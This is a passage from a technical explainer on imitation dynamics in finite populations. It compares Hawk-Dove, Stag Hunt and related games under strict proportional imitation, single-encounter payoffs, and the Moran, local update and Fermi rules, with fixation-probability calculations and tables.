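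The population stops at 51 hawks, rather than the 50 that the replicator equation leads to, because players don't play against themselves. The threshold in the Stag Hunt shifts for the same reason. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* includes a game against oneself in each player's payoff. Under that convention, the balance point here would be exactly N/2.

The extra hawk also shows that imitators don't necessarily stop where they would choose to, because they compare what other players earn now and overlook the effect of their own switch. With ten players, n* is 6. When there are five hawks, hawks earn 0.33 on average and doves earn 0.22, so a dove eventually copies a hawk. The switch lowers everyone's average payoff to 0.17, leaving all ten players worse off, including the one who switched. Players who worked out what they would earn after switching would stop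 at five hawks, where neither a hawk nor a dove could gain by changing.

### When the balance point is not a whole number

The population can stop at n*, where average payoffs are equal, only if n* is a whole number. With eleven players, for example, n* is 6.5. Galla restricts the analysis to even N for this reason, but the transition probabilities also determine what happens when N is odd.

| Hawks, n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
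|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk payoff minus dove payoff, N = 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.33 | all hawks |
| Hawk payoff minus dove payoff, N = 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.35 |

With ten players, the population stops at six hawks. With eleven, hawks earn slightly more than doves when there are six hawks, so their number can only rise to seven. When there are seven, they earn slightly less, so their number can only fall back to six. Once the population reaches either number, it alternates between the two forever. The two states form a closed class, although neither is absorbing, and no mixed start leads to a uniform state.

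Most steps produce no successful copying, so the population does not switch between six and seven hawks at every step. The payoff gap has size 0.05 in both states, so the chances of leaving them differ only in the number of ways to draw a hawk and a dove. That number is proportional to 6 × 5 = 30 with six hawks and 7 × 4 = 28 with seven. In the long run, the population therefore spends 28/58 of its time, or 48%, with six hawks and 52% with seven.

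In the population of ten, the same six players stay hawks permanently and the other four stay doves. In the population of eleven, any hawk may be the next to switch, and then any dove, so in the long run every player is a hawk about 59% of the time.

When n* lies strictly between two neighbouring states in an anti-coordination game, those states form a closed class unless one of them is uniform, which happens only in tiny populations. With three players in this Hawk-Dove game, n* is 2.5. Two hawks earn more than the one dove, so the dove copies them and the population becomes all hawks. With four players, the population stops at three hawks, and with five it alternates between three and four.

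The population stops completely at a mixture of hawks and doves only when the balance point is a whole number. If the prize is 1 and the loss from injury is 3, this requires N to be a multiple of three. A small change in payoffs can also move the balance point off a whole number. If the prize rises from 1 to 1.01 while the loss remains 2, the balance point for ten players moves from 6 to 6.05. The population then alternates between six and seven hawks instead of stopping, and spends about 94% of its time at six. The lasting mixture is therefore much more robust than the complete halt that Galla describes.

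Other rules under which players never copy someone who did worse can produce similar closed classes. In *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, Fu and Ramazi (2020) proved that a population whose players copy the highest earner, and may each have different payoffs, almost surely ends up in an equilibrium or a "fluctuation set", a closed class with more than one state. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* gives an example with six types of player, in which the range of the fluctuations, as a share of the population, narrowed as N rose from 40 to 320. When everyone has the same Hawk-Dove payoffs and follows strict proportional imitation, that range is exactly one player, or 9% of a population of 11 and 1% of a population of 101.

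### If players with equal payoffs can switch

Galla's parameter ν relaxes the rule that players with equal payoffs never copy each other, which might seem to be the only reason the mixture survives. An A player and a B player with equal average payoffs each switch to the other's strategy at a rate proportional to ν/2. Galla's formula also adds the same amount to the rate at which players copy someone who earns more.

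If ν is positive, six hawks among ten players is no longer an absorbing state. The number of hawks moves to five or seven with equal probability. With five hawks, hawks earn more than doves, and with seven they earn less, so in both cases the only possible move is back to six. The population is confined to three states instead of one, and it still can't become uniform. With eleven players, no mixed state has equal payoffs, so the population alternates between six and seven hawks as before.

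*Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* describes the same three-state pattern for its own process when the balance point is a whole number.

Switching between equal payoffs makes more difference in other games. The nine stag and hare hunters can now leave their balance point and eventually all hunt stag or all hunt hare, with equal probability. If payoffs are equal at every n, the population drifts at random until it is uniform, instead of staying at its starting point. But in Hawk-Dove, the population can reach a uniform state only if players sometimes copy someone who earns less. This is possible under the local update rule, which Galla also analyses.

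### Must imitation end with everyone playing one strategy?

For strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, the answer depends on the game and sometimes on the exact population size. With two strategies and one update at a time, a population is certain to become uniform from every mixed start if and only if two conditions hold:

- D(n) is not zero at any mixed state.
- There are no two neighbouring mixed states where the lower has a positive D and the higher has a negative D.

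The ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt meet both conditions. Ten-player Hawk-Dove violates the first and eleven-player Hawk-Dove violates the second.

In a well-mixed Hawk-Dove population whose players compare average payoffs, proportional imitation keeps the last few hawks or doves from disappearing, because an inferior strategy cannot replace a more successful one. General statements about imitation often overlook such exceptions. Szabó and Fáth write that all imitation rules can reach a homogeneous state sooner or later in a finite system, although their review describes this restriction on proportional imitation. The Hawk-Dove case is also a counterexample to the general inference that Ishikawa and Fontanari draw, but not to their result, because their players compare single encounters.

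*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) states the missing assumption: any strategy in use, unless everyone already uses it, has some chance of gaining players in the next period. A series of such gains can then take the population from any mixed state to one where everyone plays the same strategy. Without mutation, this assumption holds for the Moran process and many models of imitation. It fails for strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, because the strategy with the lower average can never gain a player.

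The assumption is sufficient but not necessary for the population to end up uniform. It fails in the ten-player Stag Hunt, where five stag hunters have no chance of becoming six, but the population still ends up uniform because the other strategy can spread to every player. A population needs only one strategy that can keep gaining players until it takes over.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, avoid the problem by defining an "imitation dynamic" as a process in which absent strategies remain absent and non-uniform states are transient, meaning the population eventually leaves them for good. By this definition, strict proportional imitation with average payoffs is an imitation dynamic in the ten-player Stag Hunt but not in ten-player Hawk-Dove.

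Veller and Hayward argue that their assumption is not very restrictive, because the chance that an unsuccessful strategy spreads can be as small as one likes. This is reasonable over a limited time. If hawks and doves copied a lower earner only once in a billion comparisons, an observer would see much the same mixture as under the strict rule. But the assumption changes the eventual outcome. The ten players stay at six hawks and four doves if they never copy a lower earner, but if there is any positive chance of doing so at every mixed state, they are certain to end up all hawks or all doves, however long it takes.

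The result also depends on players updating one at a time. If everyone updates together, several players can switch in the same step and move the population past the balance point. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* proves that, with simultaneous updates, a population whose balance point is not a whole number eventually becomes uniform, although this can take extremely long.

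## What changes if players compare the payoff of a single encounter?

If each payoff comes from one encounter, a player with the generally worse strategy may get lucky, and a player with the better strategy may then switch to the worse one. The number of players using a strategy can therefore rise or fall from most mixed states. In games with two strategies, this usually guarantees that everyone ends up playing the same one. This includes Hawk-Dove, where the population stays mixed forever if players compare average payoffs.

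### Luck in the Stag Hunt

Suppose the ten stag and hare hunters still follow strict proportional imitation, but the focal player and the model each play one game against a random opponent before comparing payoffs. They draw new opponents at every step, so the next state still depends only on n, the number of stag hunters.

A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability (n − 1)/9 and earns 4, and otherwise earns nothing. A hare hunter always earns 3. The largest gap between a stag hunter's result and a hare hunter's is 3, so a hare hunter who sees a 4 switches with probability 1/3, while a stag hunter who earned nothing and sees a 3 always switches. The probabilities of gaining and losing a stag hunter are

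$$T^+(n)=\frac{10-n}{10}\cdot\frac n9\cdot\frac{n-1}{9}\cdot\frac13,\qquad T^-(n)=\frac n{10}\cdot\frac{10-n}{9}\cdot\frac{10-n}{9}.$$

With five stag hunters, these are about 0.04 and 0.15. When players compare average payoffs, they are 0 and 0.11. The expected change is the same because the net flow under proportional copying depends only on mean payoffs. Luck adds the same amount of movement in each direction, but a few lucky steps can still change the outcome by carrying the population across the balance point at 7.75 stag hunters.

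### Calculating the fixation probability

To find out how often that happens, we can solve the one-step equation for the fixation probability $\phi_n$, as Traulsen and Hauert do. Rearranging it gives

$$\phi_{n+1}-\phi_n=\gamma_n\,(\phi_n-\phi_{n-1}),\qquad \gamma_n=\frac{T^-(n)}{T^+(n)}.$$

Each additional A player therefore raises the chance that A takes over by $\gamma_n$ times as much as the previous one did. The first player raises it from 0 to $\phi_1$, the second adds $\gamma_1\phi_1$, the third adds $\gamma_1\gamma_2\phi_1$, and so on. All N increases must add up to 1, which determines $\phi_1$. Adding up the first n of them gives

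$$\phi_n=\frac{1+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_k}{1+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_k}.$$

This formula works for any update rule that changes n by at most one per step, as long as $T^+(n)$ is positive at every mixed state.

In the Stag Hunt, the ratio is

$$\gamma_n=\frac{3(10-n)}{n-1}.$$

At n = 1 this would mean dividing by zero. A lone stag hunter has nobody to hunt with and always earns nothing, so nobody ever copies them. Stag hunting has then already lost, and we can set $\phi_1=0$ and start the products at $\gamma_2$ instead. The increases from $\phi_1$ to $\phi_2$, from $\phi_2$ to $\phi_3$ and so on are in the proportions

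1, 24, 252, 1,512, 5,670, 13,608, 20,412, 17,496 and 6,561,

which add up to 65,536. The first six add up to 21,067, so seven stag hunters take over with probability 21,067/65,536, or 0.32. Adding the next number gives 41,479/65,536, or 0.63, for eight.

| Stag hunters at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of losses to gains | – | 24 | 10.5 | 6 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
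| Chance that all hunt stag, average payoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all hunt stag, single encounters | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The sudden jump between seven and eight becomes a gradual rise. Hare hunters also have an advantage when they are rare, because they don't need a partner. A lone hare hunter among nine stag hunters takes over with probability 0.10, but a lone stag hunter among nine hare hunters never does.

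Luck matters less in larger populations. With 100 players, the balance point is 75.25 stag hunters. Stag hunting takes over with probability 0.12 if 70 players start as stag hunters, and 0.88 if 80 do. With 1,000 players, the probability that stag hunting takes over is less than 0.001 if 700 start as stag hunters.

### Why the population ends up uniform

If a game's four payoffs are all different, players who compare single encounters are certain to end up all playing the same strategy. Only one strategy can earn the highest of the four payoffs. A player who has just earned it has done better than everyone using the other strategy, so any of those players might switch. The strategy with the highest payoff can therefore keep gaining players until everyone uses it.

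One possible obstacle is that the highest payoff may require two players with the same strategy, so a player who is the only one using that strategy can't earn it. But this player's payoff differs from both payoffs that the others can earn, so either someone might copy the strategy, which can then spread, or the lone player might switch, which makes the population uniform.

This argument can fail when payoffs are tied. Suppose two A players each get a payoff of 1 when they meet, and every other encounter gives both players 0. If only one A player is left, everyone gets 0, and the population never changes again.

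The argument also shows which strategy wins in some games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a mixed population always ends up with everyone defecting, although cooperators can spread for a while by luck. A defector who has just earned 2 against another defector may copy a cooperator who has just earned 3 against another cooperator. With five cooperators and five defectors, about 12% of strategy changes are from defection to cooperation. But cooperation can never take over, because the last defector would meet only cooperators, always earn 4 and have no reason to switch. A lone cooperator always earns 1, which is less than any defector earns, so nobody copies them.

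In Hawk-Dove, the luck of a single encounter does change where the population ends up. A hawk earns 1 against a dove, which is the highest payoff, so the last hawk never switches. The last dove always earns nothing, and it may copy a hawk that has just earned 1 by meeting it. A mixed population of ten is therefore certain to end up all hawks, instead of stopping at six hawks and four doves.

The population may stay mixed for a long time first. With nine hawks and one dove, most hawks fight each other and lose 1/2, so the dove is four times as likely to gain an imitator as to switch. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, note the same asymmetry in the Snowdrift game, where a lone defector does better than the cooperators whichever opponents it meets.

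### If the two players compare the game they just played together

So far, the focal player and the model have drawn their opponents separately. Hauert and Miękisz show that if the two players instead play each other and compare their payoffs from that game, the direction of change depends only on what the two strategies earn against each other.

If players compare payoffs from a single encounter, luck no longer affects which strategy takes over. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter earns nothing while the hare hunter earns 3, so stag hunters can copy hare hunters but never the reverse. Hare hunting therefore takes over from every mixed start, even one with nine stag hunters. The payoff two stag hunters earn together no longer matters, because players with the same strategy have nothing to copy from each other.

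The effect is weaker if the two players also have other opponents. In the Snowdrift game, Hauert and Miękisz measure the cost of cooperation by a ratio r between 0 and 1. In a large population whose players draw all their opponents at random, a share 1 − r cooperates in the long run. If each player has four opponents, including the player they compare themselves with, the share falls to 1 − 5r/3. For r = 0.3, it falls from 70% to 50%.

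Something similar happens if only one pair plays before each update. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) examines this case for a version of the Moran process. One of its examples is a Harmony game, in which cooperation is the better choice against either opponent. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0.01 each, and when the strategies meet, the defector earns 0.75 and the cooperator 0.25. With one game per update, defection takes over from almost every starting state, because only encounters between the two strategies matter and the defector earns more in them. With ten or more games per update, cooperation wins almost every time, as the replicator equation predicts. In a Stag Hunt, it takes about 100 games per update for the results to match the equation.

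"One encounter" is therefore not a complete description of a model. It also has to specify who meets whom before the comparison.

### Majority voting

*N-player game formulation of the majority-vote model of opinion dynamics* (Soares and Fontanari, 2024) describes a game in which people hold one of two opinions and benefit from agreeing with those around them. The focal player and the model each join a randomly drawn discussion group. A player wins if most of their group shares their opinion and loses if most of the group disagrees. In the unbiased version, a coin toss settles ties. There are only two payoffs, so under strict proportional imitation a loser who observes a winner with the other opinion always switches.

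As mentioned earlier, Fontanari argues that comparing mean payoffs would freeze this game at its starting point, because they are the same for everyone.

The mean payoffs are equal only when the population is split evenly. If 60% hold opinion A in a large population that meets in groups of four, an A supporter wins 79% of the time and a B supporter 57%. Both figures exceed half because players count towards their own group's majority. If players compared these means, A would spread until everyone held it, and only an evenly split population would freeze.

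Fontanari's conclusion holds for an even split. Comparing single results breaks the deadlock because some supporters of each opinion are outnumbered in their own group, and by symmetry each opinion then wins half the time. When 60% support A, some people also switch to B, the less popular opinion. A losing B supporter observes a winning A supporter in 34% of comparisons between the two camps, and a losing A supporter observes a winning B supporter in 12%, so about one switch in four is towards B.

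Soares and Fontanari simulated groups of four in populations of 200 to 3,200, with 100,000 runs for each starting point. As in the Stag Hunt, an opinion's chance of taking over rises gradually as its starting share passes the balance point, and the rise is steeper in larger populations. The range of starting shares from which either opinion has a realistic chance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of population size, so quadrupling the population halves the range. When 52% held opinion A at the start, individual runs strayed noticeably from the replicator equation even with 10,000 people, while runs with 100,000 followed it closely.

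### Punishing people who don't contribute

With three strategies, luck can eliminate a strategy that would have won in an infinite population. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) gives an example from a public goods game.

Each player's payoff comes from one randomly drawn group of 50. Cooperators and punishers each contribute 1 to a common pool, which doubles every contribution and divides it among the other 49 members. Defectors contribute nothing. Punishers also pay for an institution that fines the others, but it operates only if the group has at least ten punishers. With fewer, each punisher still pays 1.5, but the institution fines no one. With ten or more, they share a total cost of 15.

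In the simulations that measured the cooperators' chances, the fine was 3 for defectors but only 0.15 for cooperators. Even in a group made up entirely of punishers, each would pay 0.30, so it is cheaper to be fined as a cooperator than to help pay for the institution. The replicator equation predicts three stages:

1. The fines make defection unprofitable, so defectors become rare.
2. Cooperators displace the punishers, who pay more than they do.
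3. The institution collapses for lack of punishers, and the few remaining defectors take over.

A finite population may never reach the third stage, because the last defector can disappear during the second. The cooperators then take over permanently, since there are no defectors left to copy.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated populations of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, with 10,000 runs for each setting. Half the players started as punishers, and the rest were cooperators and defectors in varying proportions. Punishers never took over. Cooperators were very likely to take over in small populations, but in large ones only if they started out rare. When cooperators are rare, they probably take longer to displace the punishers, which gives the fines more time to eliminate the defectors.

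The largest starting share that still gave cooperators a good chance fell in proportion to $M^{-0.15}$, where $M$ is the population size. Cooperators were almost certain to win if their starting share was $0.2M^{-0.15}$, which is 10% in a population of 100 (ten people) and 4.5% in a population of 20,000 (about 900). Because the share falls very slowly as the population grows, chance still matters in large populations.

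These simulations don't show how much of the effect comes from comparing single groups. Ishikawa and Fontanari did not run the model with average payoffs, and the defectors could die out in that case too, since heavy fines would give them the lowest average while the institution was working. A single new defector could also undo the cooperators' victory, because it would earn 2 while they earned at most 1, and nobody would be left to impose a fine.

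### When each assumption makes sense

Average payoffs are a natural choice when players have many encounters between changes of strategy. This is often true of biological evolution, where selection tends to be slow. However, *Evolutionary game theory* cites observations of fast selection and notes that people may change their behavior almost as often as they interact. Averages also make sense when gains accumulate, because a player can compare savings with a neighbor without remembering every transaction.

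The case for comparing single encounters is that people rarely know how a strategy performs against everyone. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) point out that many models of repeated games are inconsistent about memory. Players remember only the previous round when choosing a move, but know everyone's average payoff across all rounds and opponents when choosing whom to copy. A player's payoff in the last round is also an unbiased estimate of the average payoff if the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round.

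Glynatsi and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other player's by more. Players copied each other under the Fermi rule.

| Benefit compared with cost | Cooperation, average payoffs | Cooperation, last payoff only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 52% | 37% |
| 10 times | 98% | 51% |

Most of the cooperators played versions of generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after the other player cooperates and sometimes forgives a defection. Suppose the benefit is 10, the cost is 1 and players forgive 60% of defections. Cooperators earn 9 per round. In a long game, a lone defector earns 10 in 60% of rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 6. The defector earns less on average but has the higher payoff in most single-round comparisons. When selection is strong, imitation under the Fermi rule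 depends almost entirely on which payoff is higher, so defection can spread.

Strict proportional imitation avoids this problem. In 60% of comparisons the defector leads by 1, but this counts for less than the cooperator's lead of 9 in the other 40%, so the net flow is towards cooperation, as it would be with average payoffs. The lower cooperation rates in the table therefore reflect both the limited information and the nonlinear rule players applied to it.

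When players remembered two rounds with one opponent, or one round with each of two opponents, instead of only one round, cooperation rose close to the level reached with average payoffs. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that averages can be a useful approximation even for players with poor memories.

Simulating fewer encounters also takes less computation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000, in which each player chose one opponent before every round of copying. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the population. An earlier model, in which everyone played everyone, had been limited to 200 players. The larger populations mattered because the main result, that evolution can lead to the highest possible payoffs, appeared only with 1,000 players or more. Nowak reports that giving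 players more opponents didn't change the results.

In Nowak's model, several people may choose the same opponent, so some players play more games than others, which affects their total payoffs. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) also studied random numbers of games in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*. The "temperature" in the title is a measure of noise. The higher it is, the less closely copying follows payoffs.

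For strict proportional imitation, comparing the payoffs of single encounters is the better justified choice, because Schlag derived the rule for players who see only one uncertain result.

However, a few extra encounters can reverse the long-run outcome. Suppose each player in ten-player Hawk-Dove compares an average payoff over several different opponents. When only one dove is left, a hawk can meet it only once. With two opponents, a hawk that meets the dove earns 1 from it and loses 1/2 to another hawk, so the dove may still copy that hawk, and the population is certain to end up all hawks. With three opponents, even a hawk that meets the dove only breaks even. The last dove also earns nothing, so it never switches. The last hawk never switches either, so the mixture lasts forever.

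## How do the Moran, local update and Fermi rules lead to different outcomes?

Under strict proportional imitation with average payoffs, hawks and doves can coexist forever because nobody copies a player who earns less. Many models of finite populations use the Moran process, the local update rule or the Fermi rule, which all allow players to copy someone who earns less. The number of players using a strategy can then usually rise or fall from any mixed state. As a result, Hawk-Dove populations eventually become uniform, and in a Stag Hunt either strategy can take over the population from the same starting point.

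### The three rules

The Moran process comes from population genetics. A player's fitness is $f=1-w+w\pi$, where $\pi$ is the player's average payoff and $w$ is the selection strength, between 0 and 1.

1. Draw a model from the whole population, with probability proportional to fitness.
2. Draw another player at random, who takes the model's strategy.

In the biological version, the player drawn at random dies and the model's offspring takes its place.

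Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, point out that this process requires perfect information about the whole population, because a player's chance of becoming the model depends on everyone's fitness. They proposed the local update rule as an alternative. A focal player draws a model at random, as under proportional imitation, and copies it with probability

$$\frac12+\frac w2\cdot\frac{\pi_m-\pi_f}{\Delta}.$$

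Players therefore copy someone with the same payoff half the time, and someone with a slightly lower payoff slightly less often.

The Fermi rule takes its name from a function in statistical physics. It works in the same way, except that the probability of copying follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w(\pi_m-\pi_f)}}.$$

The selection strength w can be any positive number. When w = 1, a player who earns 1 less than the model copies it with probability 0.73, and a player who earns 1 more copies it with probability 0.27.

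D is the payoff gap $\pi_A-\pi_B$ at a given state, and x is the share of A players. The table shows how the rules differ in a finite population and in the limit of a very large one.

| Rule | Ratio of falls to rises, $T^-/T^+$ | Rate of change of x in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| Moran process | $f_B/f_A$ | $x(1-x)\,wD/(1-w+w\bar\pi)$ |
| Local update rule | $(\Delta-wD)/(\Delta+wD)$ | $x(1-x)\,wD/\Delta$ |
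| Fermi rule | $e^{-wD}$ | $x(1-x)\tanh(wD/2)$ |
| Strict proportional imitation | 0 if D > 0, infinite if D < 0 | $x(1-x)\,D/\Delta$ |

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert derived the "adjusted" replicator equation as the large-population limit of the Moran process. It divides the usual growth rate by the population's average fitness. They also derived the standard replicator equation as the limit of the local update rule. In *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, Claussen (2008) lists the limit for the Fermi rule beside these two. That limit depends on the hyperbolic tangent of the payoff gap, which is nearly linear for small gaps but levels off at 1, so doubling a large gap barely speeds up the spread of the better strategy.

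With two strategies in one population, all these equations have the same rest points and predict the same direction of change, differing only in speed. Traulsen and colleagues compared the Moran process and the local update rule in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 200 players, 10% of whom defected at first. Defection spread much faster under the Moran process. With their payoffs, the adjusted equation is about 1.6 times as fast as the standard one at the start and 2.7 times as fast near the end. The ratio grows because average fitness falls as defection spreads.

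### What players need to know

The local update rule is only partly local. As Claussen notes, players compare only two payoffs, but those payoffs come from games with the whole population.

However, the rule also works without average payoffs. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (2016) describes a version in which the focal player and the model each play one game against the same third player and compare their payoffs. The probability of copying is linear in the payoff difference, so averaging it over all possible opponents gives the same probability as comparing average payoffs. The transition probabilities between population states are therefore the same.

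The same argument works if the two players draw separate opponents, as long as $\Delta$ is large enough for every possible result. Switching from average payoffs to single encounters changes which strategy can win the Stag Hunt under strict proportional imitation, but not under the local update rule.

The rules also respond differently to rescaling or shifting the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has no effect under the local update rule, because $\Delta$ doubles too, but under the Fermi rule it is equivalent to doubling the selection strength. Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect under either of these rules, because both depend only on payoff differences. Under the Moran process, it weakens selection, because the same payoff gap becomes a smaller part of a player's fitness.

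### The Stag Hunt under each rule

With ten players and average payoffs, the gap between stag and hare is $D(n)=(4n-31)/9$, where n is the number of stag hunters. Take a strength of 1 for the Fermi rule, w = 1 and $\Delta=3$ for the local update rule, and a fitness of 0.5 plus half the payoff for the Moran process. The ratios of losses to gains are then

$$e^{(31-4n)/9},\qquad \frac{29-2n}{2n-2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{36}{4n+5}$$

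for the Fermi, local update and Moran rules respectively. With seven stag hunters, these come to 1.40, 1.25 and 1.09, so under every rule the population is more likely to lose a stag hunter than to gain one, but not by much. With eight, they are 0.89, 0.93 and 0.97. Putting the ratios into the formula for the fixation probability gives the following results.

| Rule | Stag wins from 7 | Stag wins from 8 | A lone hare hunter takes over |
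|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proportional imitation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fermi rule | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Local update rule | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Moran process | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Copying without regard to payoffs | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The outcome is certain under strict proportional imitation but depends on chance under the other three rules. The last column shows that this difference is not limited to populations near the balance point. Under strict imitation, nine stag hunters always convert a lone hare hunter. Under the other rules, the hare hunter takes over more often than it would by chance alone.

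The Moran results depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If every player also received a fixed 10 per game, stag hunting would win with probability 0.63 when starting from seven hunters and 0.76 when starting from eight. The other rows would stay the same.

Most of the difference between the Moran, local update and Fermi rows in the table comes from selection strength rather than the shape of the rule, because the same w can mean quite different strengths of selection under different rules. The table therefore does not show that the Moran process is inherently more random than the Fermi rule. Near the balance point, the ratio of losses to gains is about 1 − D under the Fermi rule, 1 − 2D/3 under the local update rule and 1 − D/4 under the Moran process. If we lower the strength of the Fermi rule to 2/3 to match the local update rule, its probabilities become 0.38 and 0.62, almost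 the same as the local update rule's. If we lower it to 1/4 to match the Moran process, they become 0.51 and 0.69.

Increasing the selection strength in the Fermi rule has the opposite effect. At a strength of 10, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.76, and they approach 0 and 1 as the strength grows without limit. In this game, strict proportional imitation therefore gives the same result as the Fermi rule with infinitely strong selection, even though players using strict proportional imitation may copy only rarely.

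Some versions of the local update rule can prevent a population from becoming uniform. At strength 1, the probability of copying is zero when the focal player leads by exactly $\Delta$. Suppose players earn 1 from an opponent who uses the other strategy and nothing from one who uses their own. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap in average payoffs, a lone player of either strategy leads by exactly that amount and never switches, so the population stays mixed forever. At any strength below 1, the lone player can switch, so the population can become uniform.

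### The one-third rule

If players copy without regard to payoffs, each of the N players is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone eventually uses. A single A player therefore takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favors the A player if its actual probability of taking over is higher than 1/N.

In a coordination game, a lone A player starts at a disadvantage, but A gains an advantage once enough others adopt it. The one-third rule states when the later advantage outweighs the early disadvantage. If selection is weak and the population is large, a single A player has a better than 1/N chance of taking over if and only if the balance point x* is below 1/3.

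To see where the one-third comes from, start with the formula for the fixation probability. Under weak selection, the ratio of falls to rises at state j is approximately $1-wD(j)$. Multiplying these ratios and adding up the products, as the formula requires, gives

$$\phi_1\approx\frac1N+\frac{w}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(N-j)\,D(j).$$

The payoff gap at each state has a weight of N − j, so states with few A players count most. These are the states the population must pass through before A can reach the states where it has an advantage. In a large population, the weight is proportional to 1 − x, and the average of x under these weights is

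$$\int_0^1 2x(1-x)\,dx=\frac13.$$

Because D is a straight line, its weighted average equals its value when a third of players use A. If the balance point is below 1/3, A has the higher payoff at 1/3, and selection favors a lone A player. In Traulsen and Hauert's equivalent interpretation, an invader plays on average one third of its games against its own type and two thirds against the other during an invasion.

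In a large Stag Hunt, the two strategies are equally good when 3/4 of players hunt stag and 1/4 hunt hare, so selection opposes a lone stag hunter and favors a lone hare hunter. This agrees with the last column of the table, although the table's population has only ten players and its selection is not weak. If the strategies are equally good when between 1/3 and 2/3 of players hunt stag, selection opposes a lone player of either strategy.

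### Agreement under weak selection

The derivation assumes only that the ratio of falls to rises is approximately linear in the payoff gap, which is true of many rules. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) studied how far the agreement extends in *Universality of weak selection*.

They wrote the probability of copying as a function $g(\beta z)$, where z is the model's payoff minus the focal player's and $\beta$ is the selection strength. They then expanded the fixation probability of a single player in powers of $\beta$. In the terms with $\beta$ and $\beta^2$, the function g appears only through the number

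$$\frac{2g'(0)}{g(0)},$$

which measures how steeply copying rises with the payoff difference, compared with how common it is between players with equal payoffs. For the Fermi rule this number is 1, and for the local update rule it is $2/\Delta$. Multiplying $\beta$ by a suitable constant therefore makes any two such rules agree up to the second power of $\beta$. Differences appear only from the third.

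The Moran process agrees with these rules to first order. The second-order term also depends on the curvature of the function that turns payoffs into fitness, so rescaling alone usually does not match it. A Moran process with fitness $e^{w\pi}$ is an exception. Its ratio of falls to rises is exactly $e^{-wD}$, the same as under the Fermi rule, so the fixation probabilities agree at every selection strength. *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?* (2014) proves that only one pair of a fitness-based process and an imitation process has this property for all games.

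The agreement holds only if g has a nonzero slope at zero. Wu and colleagues construct a rule that depends on the cube of the payoff difference. Its slope at zero is zero, both lower-order terms vanish, and the one-third rule generally fails.

### Why strict proportional imitation is different

Strict proportional imitation does not approach random copying as selection weakens. If we multiply every payoff difference by a small number $\beta$ and keep $\Delta$ fixed, every probability of copying is also multiplied by $\beta$. With average payoffs, the population still passes through the same states and reaches the same end, but takes $1/\beta$ times as long. At $\beta = 0$, nobody copies anyone, so the population stays where it started instead of drifting until it is uniform, as it would under random copying.

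Weakening selection doesn't change the outcome with single encounters either. It makes rises and falls rarer by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of rule. They assume that g(0) is positive, so players sometimes copy others with equal payoffs, and that g is differentiable at zero. Under strict proportional imitation, g(0) is zero and g has a corner there. They plot an example of such a function and describe the resulting process as random in its timing but deterministic in its direction. They also assume that the population can get from any mixed state to any other, which is impossible if the population moves in only one direction.

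Differentiability matters least of these assumptions. Suppose players copy with a small probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of payoffs, in addition to copying in proportion to any gain. The curve still has a corner at zero, but if the payoff effects are weak compared with $\varepsilon$, the ratio of falls to rises is about $1-\beta D/(\varepsilon\Delta)$ whether $D$ is positive or negative. This ratio is linear in the payoff gap, so the one-third rule holds.

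To approach random copying as selection weakens, a rule must let players copy those who earn slightly less about as often as those who earn the same. A positive g(0) does not guarantee this. Galla's parameter $\nu$ makes g(0) positive, but the population can still move both ways only where average payoffs are exactly equal.

### Hawks and doves near the balance point

Galla's Hawk-Dove population can stop permanently near half hawks and half doves under strict proportional imitation, but not under the local update rule, although both rules lead to the same replicator equation. When hawks and doves earn the same on average, players under the local update rule still copy each other half the time, so the number of hawks keeps changing and the population moves away from the balance point. Further out, the difference in payoffs pulls it back.

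To find where the pull becomes stronger than the random movement, Galla calculated the expected change in the squared distance from x = 1/2. With w = 1 and $\Delta=1$, this change in one step is approximately

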